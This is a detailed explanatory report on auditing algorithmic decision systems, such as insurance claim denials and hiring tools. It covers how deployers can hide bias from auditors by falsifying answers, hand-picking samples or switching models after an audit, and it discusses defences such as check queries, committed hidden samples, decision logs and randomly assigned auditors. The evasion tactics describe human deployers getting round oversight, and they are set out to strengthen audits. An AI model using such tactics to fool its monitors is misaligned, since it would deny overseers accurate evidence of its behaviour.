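The formula assumes that the auditor picks check queries at random, but an auditor can do better by considering which answers the deployer would want to change. In the insurer example, all 13 changes are among group B's refusals. If group B has 40 refusals and the auditor draws five check queries from them, the chance of catching a change rises from 12% to 78%. The insurer could avoid these check queries by refusing more of group A's valid claims instead, but that would make its overall record look worse. A few check queries among group A's approvals would guard against that tactic.

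Godinot and colleagues suggest getting known answers from crowdsourcing or from the deployer's public interface. Audits of past claims have an easier source, because the deployer has already told each claimant its decision. An auditor can contact a random selection of claimants and compare their decision letters with the deployer's records. Claims from people who have complained or appealed make poor check queries, since the deployer may guess that those people have spoken to the auditor. The auditor can't use letters to check fraud scores, which claimants usually don't see, or answers to invented test cases.

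### Knowing the right answers isn't enough

A check query records what the system decided, but an auditor may instead know what it should have decided, for example from a re-review. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* tests whether this knowledge can expose tampering. The auditor privately collects cases with their correct answers and counts how often the deployer's answers differ. Too many differences suggest tampering, because a deployer usually has to give some wrong answers to even out its refusal rates.

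The collection has to stay private. The paper proves that a deployer that knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose one that also looks fair. Privacy only partly solves the problem. In tests on US census data and photographs of celebrities, deployers could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Using more cases, up to 5,000, prevented cheating in only one of the four set-ups, in which the model had to tell whether a person was smiling. In harder tasks, which surely include judging whether a claim meets the coverage rules, even honest models make many mistakes, so the auditor has to allow for many disagreements, and a dishonest deployer can hide its changes within that allowance.

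Counting disagreements with re-reviewers works especially badly for false denials. The insurer that changed 13 wrongful refusals to approvals made those answers correct, so its altered answers agree with the re-reviewers more often than its original ones did, and the count would make it look more trustworthy. To catch this kind of change, an auditor needs evidence of the original decisions.

Without such evidence, the auditor needs to see inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained software to detect false answers from 1,500 small simulated models. They created each false answer by replacing the model's response to one case with its response to a similar case that had the opposite outcome. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

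With only yes-or-no answers, the detectors scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to all its internal layers added roughly another 0.11, so even with full access the detectors made many mistakes on average. Yet yes-or-no answers were almost as good as full access for estimating the gap between groups. If a deployer releases only its decisions, the auditor can measure bias as long as the answers weren't changed for the audit, but can't reliably tell whether they were.

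### Hiding the sample from the deployer

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that stops the deployer from learning which answers the auditor reads:

1. The auditor and the deployer agree on a candidate set, which is larger than the audit set. Either can propose cases, and the other can ask for additions or removals until the set resembles real claims.
2. The deployer runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a code that reveals none of the answers but commits the deployer to them.
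3. The auditor draws the audit set at random from the candidates and fetches those answers by private information retrieval. It encrypts the position of the answer it wants, the deployer's computer combines this request with the whole table, and the auditor decrypts the result. The deployer never learns which entry the auditor wanted.
4. The auditor verifies that the answers came from the committed table, calculates the gap and compares the check queries with their known outputs.

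The deployer doesn't have to alter its model, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps protect trade secrets. The method is also fast enough to use, since one request to a one-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

A regulator with the power to demand every decision can get much the same protection without cryptography by obtaining the complete list before drawing the sample, as HHS OIG did in its 2022 study.

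Hiding the sample forces the deployer to change answers throughout the candidate set. With 2,000 candidates, half from each group, hiding one percentage point takes ten changes, instead of the two needed with 400. But ten out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400, so an individual check query is no more likely to catch a change.

The extra protection comes from the deployer's uncertainty about which sample will be drawn. A deployer that reduces the gap exactly to the tolerance will pass at most about half the time, because the sample may happen to show a larger gap. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap below the tolerance.

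Theorem 1 in the paper gives a number of changed answers that is sufficient for a deployer to pass the audit with a chosen probability. Godinot and colleagues describe it as the number of changes that the protocol forces on a deployer, but their proof doesn't rule out passing with fewer. With an 11-point gap, a 10-point tolerance, 2,000 candidates and an audit set of 400, the theorem gives 220 changes for a 95% chance of passing, although 110 would erase the gap entirely. If the model approves about half of all cases, ordinary sampling theory suggests that around 85 would be enough.

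Even so, 85 changes are much easier to catch than ten. With 50 check queries, the auditor would expose the cautious deployer about 82% of the time. A deployer that made only ten changes would be exposed 18% of the time, as in the ordinary audit, but would also have about a 50% chance of failing.

Godinot and colleagues simulated the protocol on records of credit card defaults, on the COMPAS data about defendants and on HateDay, a collection of social media posts for detecting hate speech. The simulated deployer wanted to hide half of its gap, and the audit set was half the size of the candidate set. Three of the seven comparisons show the range of results, with 50 check queries in each:

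| Data and groups compared | Gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden sample | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubled in most comparisons, but this assumes the deployer won't risk failing the audit. In all seven comparisons, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so no number of changes could satisfy the theorem. The researchers instead counted the changes needed to erase the whole gap, which is twice what the deployer set out to hide. A deployer willing to risk failing could still hide only half the gap and would face the same chance of detection as in an ordinary audit.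 In the HateDay comparison, the deployer was hiding less than half a point, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

The protocol also can't show that the committed answers match how the deployer treats real people. A deployer could run a specially prepared model on all the candidates and use another for its customers, and only the check queries would reveal it.

### When the deployer supplies the sample

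Some audits let the deployer choose the cases. It can then pick genuine cases that make the groups look alike, without falsifying any answers. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) examined whether a supervisor with the full dataset could detect this. They used the four-fifths rule, under which a sample passes if the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable outcomes is at least 0.8. They doctored samples in several ways and compared them with the full data using seven statistical tests.

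| Data | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

A deployer that knew which tests to expect could reach the pass mark undetected on three of the seven datasets, at both sample sizes. The bank fraud dataset was the easiest to disguise because only about 1% of its cases were positive, so swapping a few of them greatly changed the ratio without making the sample look odd. A benefit agency's fraud model could have the same weakness if it flags few claimants.

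Larger samples made cheating harder. But a supervisor that holds the full data can calculate the true ratio directly, so these tests are mainly useful for proving that a deployer sent a doctored sample.

### Changing the model after the audit

A deployer can also answer the audit honestly and then change the system. The reason can be innocent, such as retraining a model or a change in coverage rules. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Facebook and political polarisation, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. The change can also be deliberate. Lafargue and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which designed cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over.

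Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage a switch could do. They assume that the new model must repeat every answer the auditor checked but can change all the others. Even if the auditor chooses the best possible cases to check, the worst-case deployer can increase the denial-rate gap by at least:

(N − B) / size of the larger group

*B* is the number of cases the auditor checks. *N* is the number of cases where a different decision would widen the gap, namely refusals in the group with the higher approval rate and approvals in the other group.

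If a model approves half of each of two groups of 5,000 people, the initial gap is zero and *N* is 5,000, made up of 2,500 refusals in the first group and 2,500 approvals in the second. If the auditor checks 400 of these cases, the deployer could still change the other 4,600 after the audit, approving nearly everyone in the first group and refusing nearly everyone in the second. This would create a gap of 4,600/5,000, or 92 points, without contradicting any checked answer. With a random sample of 400, the gap could reach about 96 points, because only around 200 of the checks would fall on cases that the deployer wants to change. To limit the possible increase to five points, the auditor would have to check at least 4,750 cases.

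A real deployer is unlikely to behave like this. The deployer in the calculation wants to discriminate as much as possible and doesn't care about accuracy or money. An insurer that did the same would have to pay about 2,300 claims it had been refusing, and patients and doctors in the second group would soon notice that almost all their claims were being refused.

When Verma and colleagues limited the deployer to ordinary models trained on data about students, borrowers and defendants, the gap grew much less than the formula allows. On the COMPAS data, it grew very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases. These experiments may understate the risk because each model had to apply one learned rule to everybody. A real deployer can add exceptions or change the threshold for certain types of claim.

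A profit-seeking insurer would be more likely to make a small change that saves money. It could refuse another 250 of the 2,500 claims it had been approving in the second group, which would create a five-point gap and, at $5,000 a claim, save $1.25 million. The insurer could easily find 250 claims that the auditor hadn't checked.

Repeating the audit on new decisions, at times the deployer can't predict, makes it harder to change answers for the audit, because the deployer then has to behave well all the time. Checking more cases in a single audit does little to prevent this. The deployer should also report every change to the model, its thresholds and the instructions staff follow when using it. An auditor who keeps a digest of the audited model file can tell whether the file has changed, but not whether thresholds or instructions stored elsewhere have.

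### What each defence needs

Comparing the deployer's answers with a second source of data requires records that the deployer doesn't control. Taiwan, for example, built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a portal where citizens can report fraudulent ones, according to the Reuters report. In 2025 it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, though the report doesn't link the fines to either source. Independent checks have also exposed problems that may not be deliberate. Godinot and colleagues cite studies in which data from TikTok's research tool didn't match what users experienced. For insurance claims, the second source could be patients' letters or doctors' payment records. Patients who volunteer their letters may not be typical, so the letters are better for catching false records than for estimating an error rate.

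A zero-knowledge proof lets a deployer prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues describe several versions, including certificates that Franzese and colleagues introduced in 2025, which verify fairness on the data a system receives in use. These certificates could help with switching because they follow the live system. However, the deployer has to run the protocol itself, which often takes considerable computation, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* described such cryptographic methods as still awaiting adoption in 2025. A proof that two groups have equal refusal rates also wouldn't replace a re-review.

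Logs of live decisions are simpler but give the auditor more of the information it needs. The deployer records each decision when it makes it, with the date, the model version, the model's output and the final outcome. If it sends the auditor a digest of the log every day, it can't change an entry later without being caught. The auditor chooses cases only after the deployer has decided them, so the deployer can't give them special treatment. The deployer could still leave decisions out of the log. To check for this, the auditor can look in the log for a few dozen claimants who have shown it their decision letters.

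| Defence | What the auditor needs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Check queries | True outputs, from claimants or a public interface | Simulations |
| Private correct answers | Correctly decided cases that the deployer hasn't seen | Benchmark data |
| Second data source | Records from claimants, doctors or the public | Taiwan's scans of Meta's ads |
| Distribution tests | The full dataset | Benchmark data |
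| Hidden sample | A deployer that will commit its answers in advance | Benchmark data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A deployer that will run the protocol | Awaiting adoption in 2025 |
| Logs of live decisions | A right to complete records | In part: HHS OIG sampled from full lists of past refusals, without digests |

None of these papers documents a deployer falsifying its answers to a bias audit, so it is unclear how common this is. The defences that have been tested on real companies are also the simplest. An auditor of past insurance claims can get most of the protection by obtaining the full list of decisions before drawing the sample, and by checking some of the records against claimants' letters. Fraud scores are harder to check because the claimant has no copy, so an auditor of a benefit agency should ask for the daily log first.

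## Choose and pay an outside auditor

An auditor may have to press a reluctant deployer for the full list of decisions and for claimants' letters to check it against. That will be harder if the deployer pays the auditor and decides who gets next year's contract. Most outside audits of algorithms work this way, and these commissioned audits now have a public record in hiring, health insurance and online platforms. In an assigned audit, someone other than the deployer chooses and pays the auditor. Hardly anyone has tried this on AI systems, and the best evidence for it comes from factories in India.

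### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

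The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the group's impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Like the denial-rate gap, this ratio doesn't show whether the tool rejected the right people, so even a perfect audit under this law couldn't measure false denials. The law also leaves out age and disability, sets no pass mark, and lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the result.

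Employers have a milder conflict of interest than insurers, because they don't usually make money by rejecting a good candidate. But a poor audit result could help a rejected candidate sue, since a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, quotes an interviewee with experience at a tool vendor: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight".

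Groves found only about 20 published audits by March 2024, in a city with some 200,000 employers. Many of those employers may not use such tools, and others can decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. One interviewee called this a huge loophole, because "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". A missing audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

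### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and, by early November 2024, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The reports came from about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one report, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same underlying results in reports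 posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 100 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one racial group and half of the comparison group, so the reported ratio is 1. If another 100 applicants of unknown race all belong to the first group, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 100 in 300 to 200 in 300, and the true ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33.

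Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation makes the extreme assumption that every unidentified applicant belongs to the same group. When they instead assumed that unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

At least one ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so auditors didn't suppress every bad result. But one auditor that issued pass verdicts never published a fail, and it passed some tools even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. When the client controls publication, readers can't tell whether no fails appeared because the auditor was lenient or because employers whose tools failed withheld the reports.

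The auditors Groves interviewed found the arithmetic easy but the data hard to get. Many employers had no record of applicants' race or sex, and some argued that they therefore couldn't be biased. One company assumed that half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed race and sex from names, which the law prohibits. Others had to fight the tool's vendor for records the employer didn't have.

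The law did have some benefits. It gave auditors a standard test, and some said it had led companies to adopt wider safeguards for their AI systems.

### Why enforcement didn't fix it

An employer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for one violation that lasts a year. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that fine, its expected cost is about $5,500. Some auditors told Groves that clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law.

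In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

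According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, some of the 17 possible violations concerned the auditor's independence. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to investigate all 17.

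Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, is generally more aggressive about enforcement. That could lead to more audits, but employers would still choose their auditors and could keep using a biased tool.

### UnitedHealth's commissioned reviews

UnitedHealth commissioned its reviews voluntarily. Its chief executive, Stephen Hemsley, promised them to shareholders in June 2025, and the company released the first on 19 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025). One of the consultancies, FTI Consulting, examined how UnitedHealthcare approves and refuses care. It read the company's policies and 62 regulatory audits from the previous two years.

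FTI found that the insurer took no documented corrective action in nine of the 62 cases, Healthcare Dive reported. Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth releases companywide policy audit report* says the corrective actions in those nine were not fully remediated, which could mean that the company had started to fix the problems but not finished. Becker's also reports that 42% of the audits had no negative findings. About 36 did, so the insurer's response was incomplete or undocumented in a quarter of the cases that needed one. UnitedHealth promised a system for tracking audit findings, with due dates, as part of 23 action plans across its businesses.

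FTI's review covered only current policies. It didn't test whether the company's controls worked, and it gave no opinion on whether the company complied with the law. With that scope, it could answer some questions about denials but not the ones that matter most to a claimant:

| Question | Could FTI's review answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the insurer have written rules for reviewing requests? | Yes |
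| Did it record a response when regulators found a fault? | Yes |
| Did staff follow the rules in a particular case? | No, because FTI didn't test the controls |
| Was a refused patient entitled to care? | No, this needs a re-review of the patient's file |
| Were refusals in earlier years lawful? | No, FTI looked at current policies and gave no legal opinion |
| Do false denials fall more heavily on one group? | No, this needs re-reviewed cases from each group |

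UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context* says the review found the company's Medicaid and commercial plans "100% compliant" with accreditation benchmarks. That figure doesn't cover Medicare Advantage, the source of the nursing home refusals in the Lokken lawsuit. Accreditation also measures procedures, so a plan could meet every benchmark for writing and updating its rules and still have a high false denial rate.

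A second review, released in November 2026, covered UnitedHealthcare's medical policies, which set out when it will pay for a treatment. They are worth reviewing because overly strict ones can cause false denials, as with the refused walker. FTI and another firm, Rubrum Advising, examined nine policies and found that clinical research supported all of them. But even if the firms had picked the policies at random, nine passes out of nine would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 28% of the company's policies being faulty. The firms instead picked policies to cover areas with different amounts of clinical evidence, so we can conclude even less about the rest.

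FTI can test individual records when a client asks. UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context* describes a July 2026 review of HouseCalls, a programme that sends clinicians to members' homes. The diagnoses they record can increase what Medicare pays the insurer, so the profitable error is a diagnosis that the patient's records don't support. FTI checked a statistical sample. Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth* reported that FTI couldn't validate 17 diagnoses from the visit records alone. UnitedHealth then searched those patients' wider histories for support, and FTI accepted 12 of the 17 on a second review.

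The second look may well have been right, since a diagnosis can be genuine even if the visit record is thin. But rechecking only the failures can only lower the error count. In an audit of denials, this would mean letting the insurer search for new reasons to uphold denials that reviewers had found wrongful. If an auditor allows this, reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the denials they had found correct.

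The choice of question mattered too. In *UHC’s HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*, Kelly quotes researchers who objected that FTI hadn't examined what happens to patients after the visit. Even when a diagnosis is accurate, the insurer can earn money for a condition that nobody goes on to treat.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays the auditor. In the first round, Google and Meta hired the accounting firm EY, X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which also produced a fifth of the New York hiring reports.

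Article 37 has stricter rules on auditors than Local Law 144. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. No firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a plan for following the recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report but can remove confidential information.

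The audits must cover appeals. Article 20 of the act gives users at least six months to appeal decisions such as the removal of a post. The platform must handle appeals in a timely, diligent and non-discriminatory way, and can't decide them by automated means alone. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met these duties. But the act sets no limit on how many appeals a platform may wrongly reject, so a positive opinion on Article 20 is not evidence of a low false denial rate.

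A reader should look for how many rejected appeals the auditor decided afresh, and for any breakdown by language or type of user. If the auditor only checked that the appeal form worked and that staff took part in decisions, the audit can't show whether those decisions were right. Users can also take a rejected appeal to an outside dispute body, whose rulings provide a separate check.

### The Gujarat experiment

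Nobody has run a controlled test comparing commissioned and assigned audits of AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the closest comparison, a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat's courts had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

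These safeguards didn't work. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely read them. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored its results.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a package of four changes:

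1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the backchecks.

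Backchecking a fifth of the visits is enough to make repeated cheating risky. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them backchecked.

Late in the second year, the same agencies also backchecked a random sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, a fall of 80%.

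Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports posed the greatest risk to these plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

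Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. They found separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Random assignment without backchecks might achieve much less, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could save money by not taking measurements. Backchecks might also achieve less if plants could still replace a strict auditor.

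### What carries over to AI audits

An insurer that buys an audit wants a low count of false denials, just as a factory wants a low pollution reading, and both can hire a different auditor next year. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency had more business at stake. This makes the problem less likely to be peculiar to Gujarat, although Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

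Each part of the package has an equivalent in an audit of refused claims:

| Gujarat | Audit of refused claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws an auditor from an approved list | There are few qualified firms |
| Central pay | A fund pays, using a levy on all deployers | Somebody needs the power to collect the levy |
| Backchecks | New reviewers decide a random 20% of the auditor's cases | Honest reviewers disagree |
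| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for agreeing with the backchecks | Auditor and backchecker may share the same mistake |

There are few auditors to choose from. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 behind the New York reports, and three of them produced 56% of the reports. Drawing lots among so few firms still stops a deployer from picking the most lenient one, but it works less well if the firms all depend on the same clients for other business.

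False denials are harder to measure than emissions. A backcheck in Gujarat compared two instrument readings, but two doctors can read the same file and honestly disagree about whether a patient needed nursing care. Claims are easier to recheck in one way, because a second reviewer can see exactly the file that the first one saw. Emissions change from day to day, so some of the mismatches in Gujarat were probably innocent.

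An auditor of auditors can allow for honest disagreement by checking which way the disagreements go. Suppose 30% of the refusals in an audit are wrongful, and the auditor and the backchecker each misjudge one case in ten. Even if both are honest, they will disagree on about 14 of 80 backchecked cases. In about seven of those, only the backchecker will call the refusal wrongful, and in the other seven only the auditor will.

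Now suppose the auditor reports only half of the refusals they believe were wrongful. Disagreements rise only to about 21, which might not look suspicious. But in about 17 of them, the backchecker calls the refusal wrongful and the auditor doesn't, while only about four go the other way. A split that lopsided would rarely happen by chance. The backcheckers must not know the auditor's verdicts, and any bonus for the auditor should depend on agreement with the backcheckers, not on the number of wrongful refusals found, which would reward the auditor for calling correct refusals wrongful.

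Backchecks can't catch a mistake that both reviewers share, such as following a coverage guideline that is stricter than the law. They also can't reveal documents missing from the file, whereas pollution inspectors could take their own sample from the chimney.

The largest uncertainty is whether deployers would respond as the factories did. Gujarat's regulator could already fine or close a plant, and often did when it had evidence, so honest reports made that threat credible. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit shows bias doesn't have to change anything, so an honest auditor might report worse results without any benefit to applicants.

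### Grade the audit's independence

An auditor, regulator or claimant can compare these arrangements on the scale from 0 to 3 by Ghanem and Al-Bander. Besides who controls the auditor, it grades the records that the audit relies on and the AI tools that the auditor shares with the system under audit. Although designed for AI agents, it needs little change for audits of claims:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Who could have altered the records | Auditor's AI tools, if any |
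|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system | Anyone; the audit relies on the system's or deployer's own account | Same model and set-up as the deployer's |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | The deployer or its supplier, which keeps the logs | Different model version, some shared tools |
| 2 | An outside firm that the deployer pays | Nobody after the event, because outsiders hold digests of the logs | Different supplier and model family |
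| 3 | An outsider that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Nobody, because secure hardware certifies each record as the system makes it | No shared AI, and a separate route to the data |

The column on AI tools matters when auditors use AI to read thousands of claim files. If the auditor's model comes from the same family as the insurer's, both may miss the same evidence. A doctor who reads the original file avoids that problem.

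Since the lowest score sets the overall grade, a reader should ask for all three scores. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander use to illustrate the scale, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch and report from 0% to 52% of faults in the worst case. These percentages come from assumed values, not measurements.

In the first column, Local Law 144 audits, the platform audits, UnitedHealth's reviews and Gujarat's old system all score 2. Gujarat's new system and the inspector general's re-review of Medicare Advantage refusals score 3. Gujarat's results suggest that the 90% reporting rate Ghanem and Al-Bander assume for firms paid by their clients can be far too high. Under the old system, 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance, so auditors missed or hid at least 29% of violations, and more if some plants were within the limit. Some of those auditors may never have taken the measurements,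 so the share they missed or hid isn't strictly comparable with the 90% reporting rate.

An independent auditor can also ask the wrong question. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the check was complete, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. For an audit of denials, the record should give the number of denials in the period, the number the auditor re-reviewed (zero in FTI's policy review), and the reason for every exclusion.

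A deployer can get closer to grade 3 without waiting for a law. It could pay the whole fee into an account it doesn't control, and let a regulator or claimants' organisation choose the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. It would still have to give the auditor access by contract, since no outsider could compel it to.

### Contract terms that protect the auditor

If the deployer does choose the auditor, the contract decides much of what the audit can find. These terms respond to problems in the audits above:

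| Term | What the contract should provide | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | A fixed sum, set in advance and payable whatever the result | Gujarat's audits cost less than the measurements |
| Publication | The auditor may publish the findings by a fixed date | New York employers could withhold or remove reports |
| Access | All decisions, case files and change logs, with the auditor drawing the sample | New York auditors struggled to get basic data |
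| Other work | None for the deployer for at least a year before and after | Firms may soften findings to win other contracts |
| Dismissal | A term of several years that the deployer can't end because of a finding | Gujarat's plants could replace a strict auditor |
| Expiry | The findings lapse when the model, thresholds or coverage rules change | A deployer can quote an audit of a system it no longer uses |

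The fee is a quick test of whether the work is possible. If a doctor charges $150 to review a file, and two doctors each review 400 files, the reviews alone cost $120,000. A firm that offers to do the whole audit for $20,000 can't be planning to pay for those reviews. A fixed fee doesn't remove bias, since advisers on flat fees still leaned towards their clients in the experiments by Moore and colleagues. It also lets an auditor profit by doing less work, so the contract should include payment for separate reviewers to recheck a fifth of the cases.

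A right to publish needs some limits, because claim files contain private medical details and a deployer should be able to point out factual errors before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to do this without influencing the conclusions. For example, the deployer could submit its corrections in writing, to be published with the auditor's replies. The paper also recommends standard terms for every audit, so a company can't shop around for an auditor who will accept weaker ones.

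Limits on other work should cover help preparing for the audit. Groves found firms in New York selling four services: getting employers ready for an audit, conducting it, advising on how to reduce bias and certifying other firms' audits. Some companies refused to audit clients they had prepared, because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. Others combined auditing with consultancy. Repeat audits create a similar conflict of interest, which a ban on other work doesn't remove. FTI, for example, produced its first review for UnitedHealth in December 2025 and two more in July and November 2026. A contract for all three, signed at the start, would have given FTI less reason to worry about being hired for the next review, though the repeat work isn't evidence of leniency.

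Vague wording can undo all of these terms. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five audits of software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The profession's standard was meant to make laboratories restrict the software's use wherever testing had exposed failures. None of the audits set such restrictions, yet all five could be read as complying, because the standard required laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they could do with little or no testing. A contract that requires an auditor to "consider the accuracy of denials" has the same weakness. It should require the auditor to draw 400 refusals at random from the full list, have two qualified reviewers decide each one afresh, and publish the number they find wrongful in each group.

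## Use outside appeal bodies as a standing check

A contracted audit examines a system once, and the deployer may change the system the following month, whereas an outside appeal body works all year. Each time it rehears a refusal, someone the deployer didn't hire decides the case afresh. Thousands of these decisions can serve as a continuing audit if the body records how each case arrived, whether anyone examined the evidence, the verdict and the reasons for it, the person's group, and what the AI system had recommended. The body also needs the deployer's total number of refusals. The newest of these bodies rule on social media posts in the EU, and one of the oldest hears health insurance cases in California.

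### A removed photo

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes a Czech photographer of artistic nudes who disputed Facebook's removal of a picture in December 2025. Both nipples were blurred, in line with Meta's rules.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why and how to challenge the decision. One option is the platform's internal complaint process under Article 20, which can be hard to use. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure.

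The other option, short of going to court, is a certified dispute body under Article 21. Users can go there without complaining to the platform first, but many don't know these bodies exist. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by an association of dispute bodies, describes a platform that mentions them only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU".

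The photographer's dispute went to Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's media regulator certified. The process has four steps:

1. Staff check that the dispute falls within the centre's scope and that the user has supplied enough information.
2. The centre asks the platform for the post and allows 30 days for a reply.
3. A reviewer decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account.
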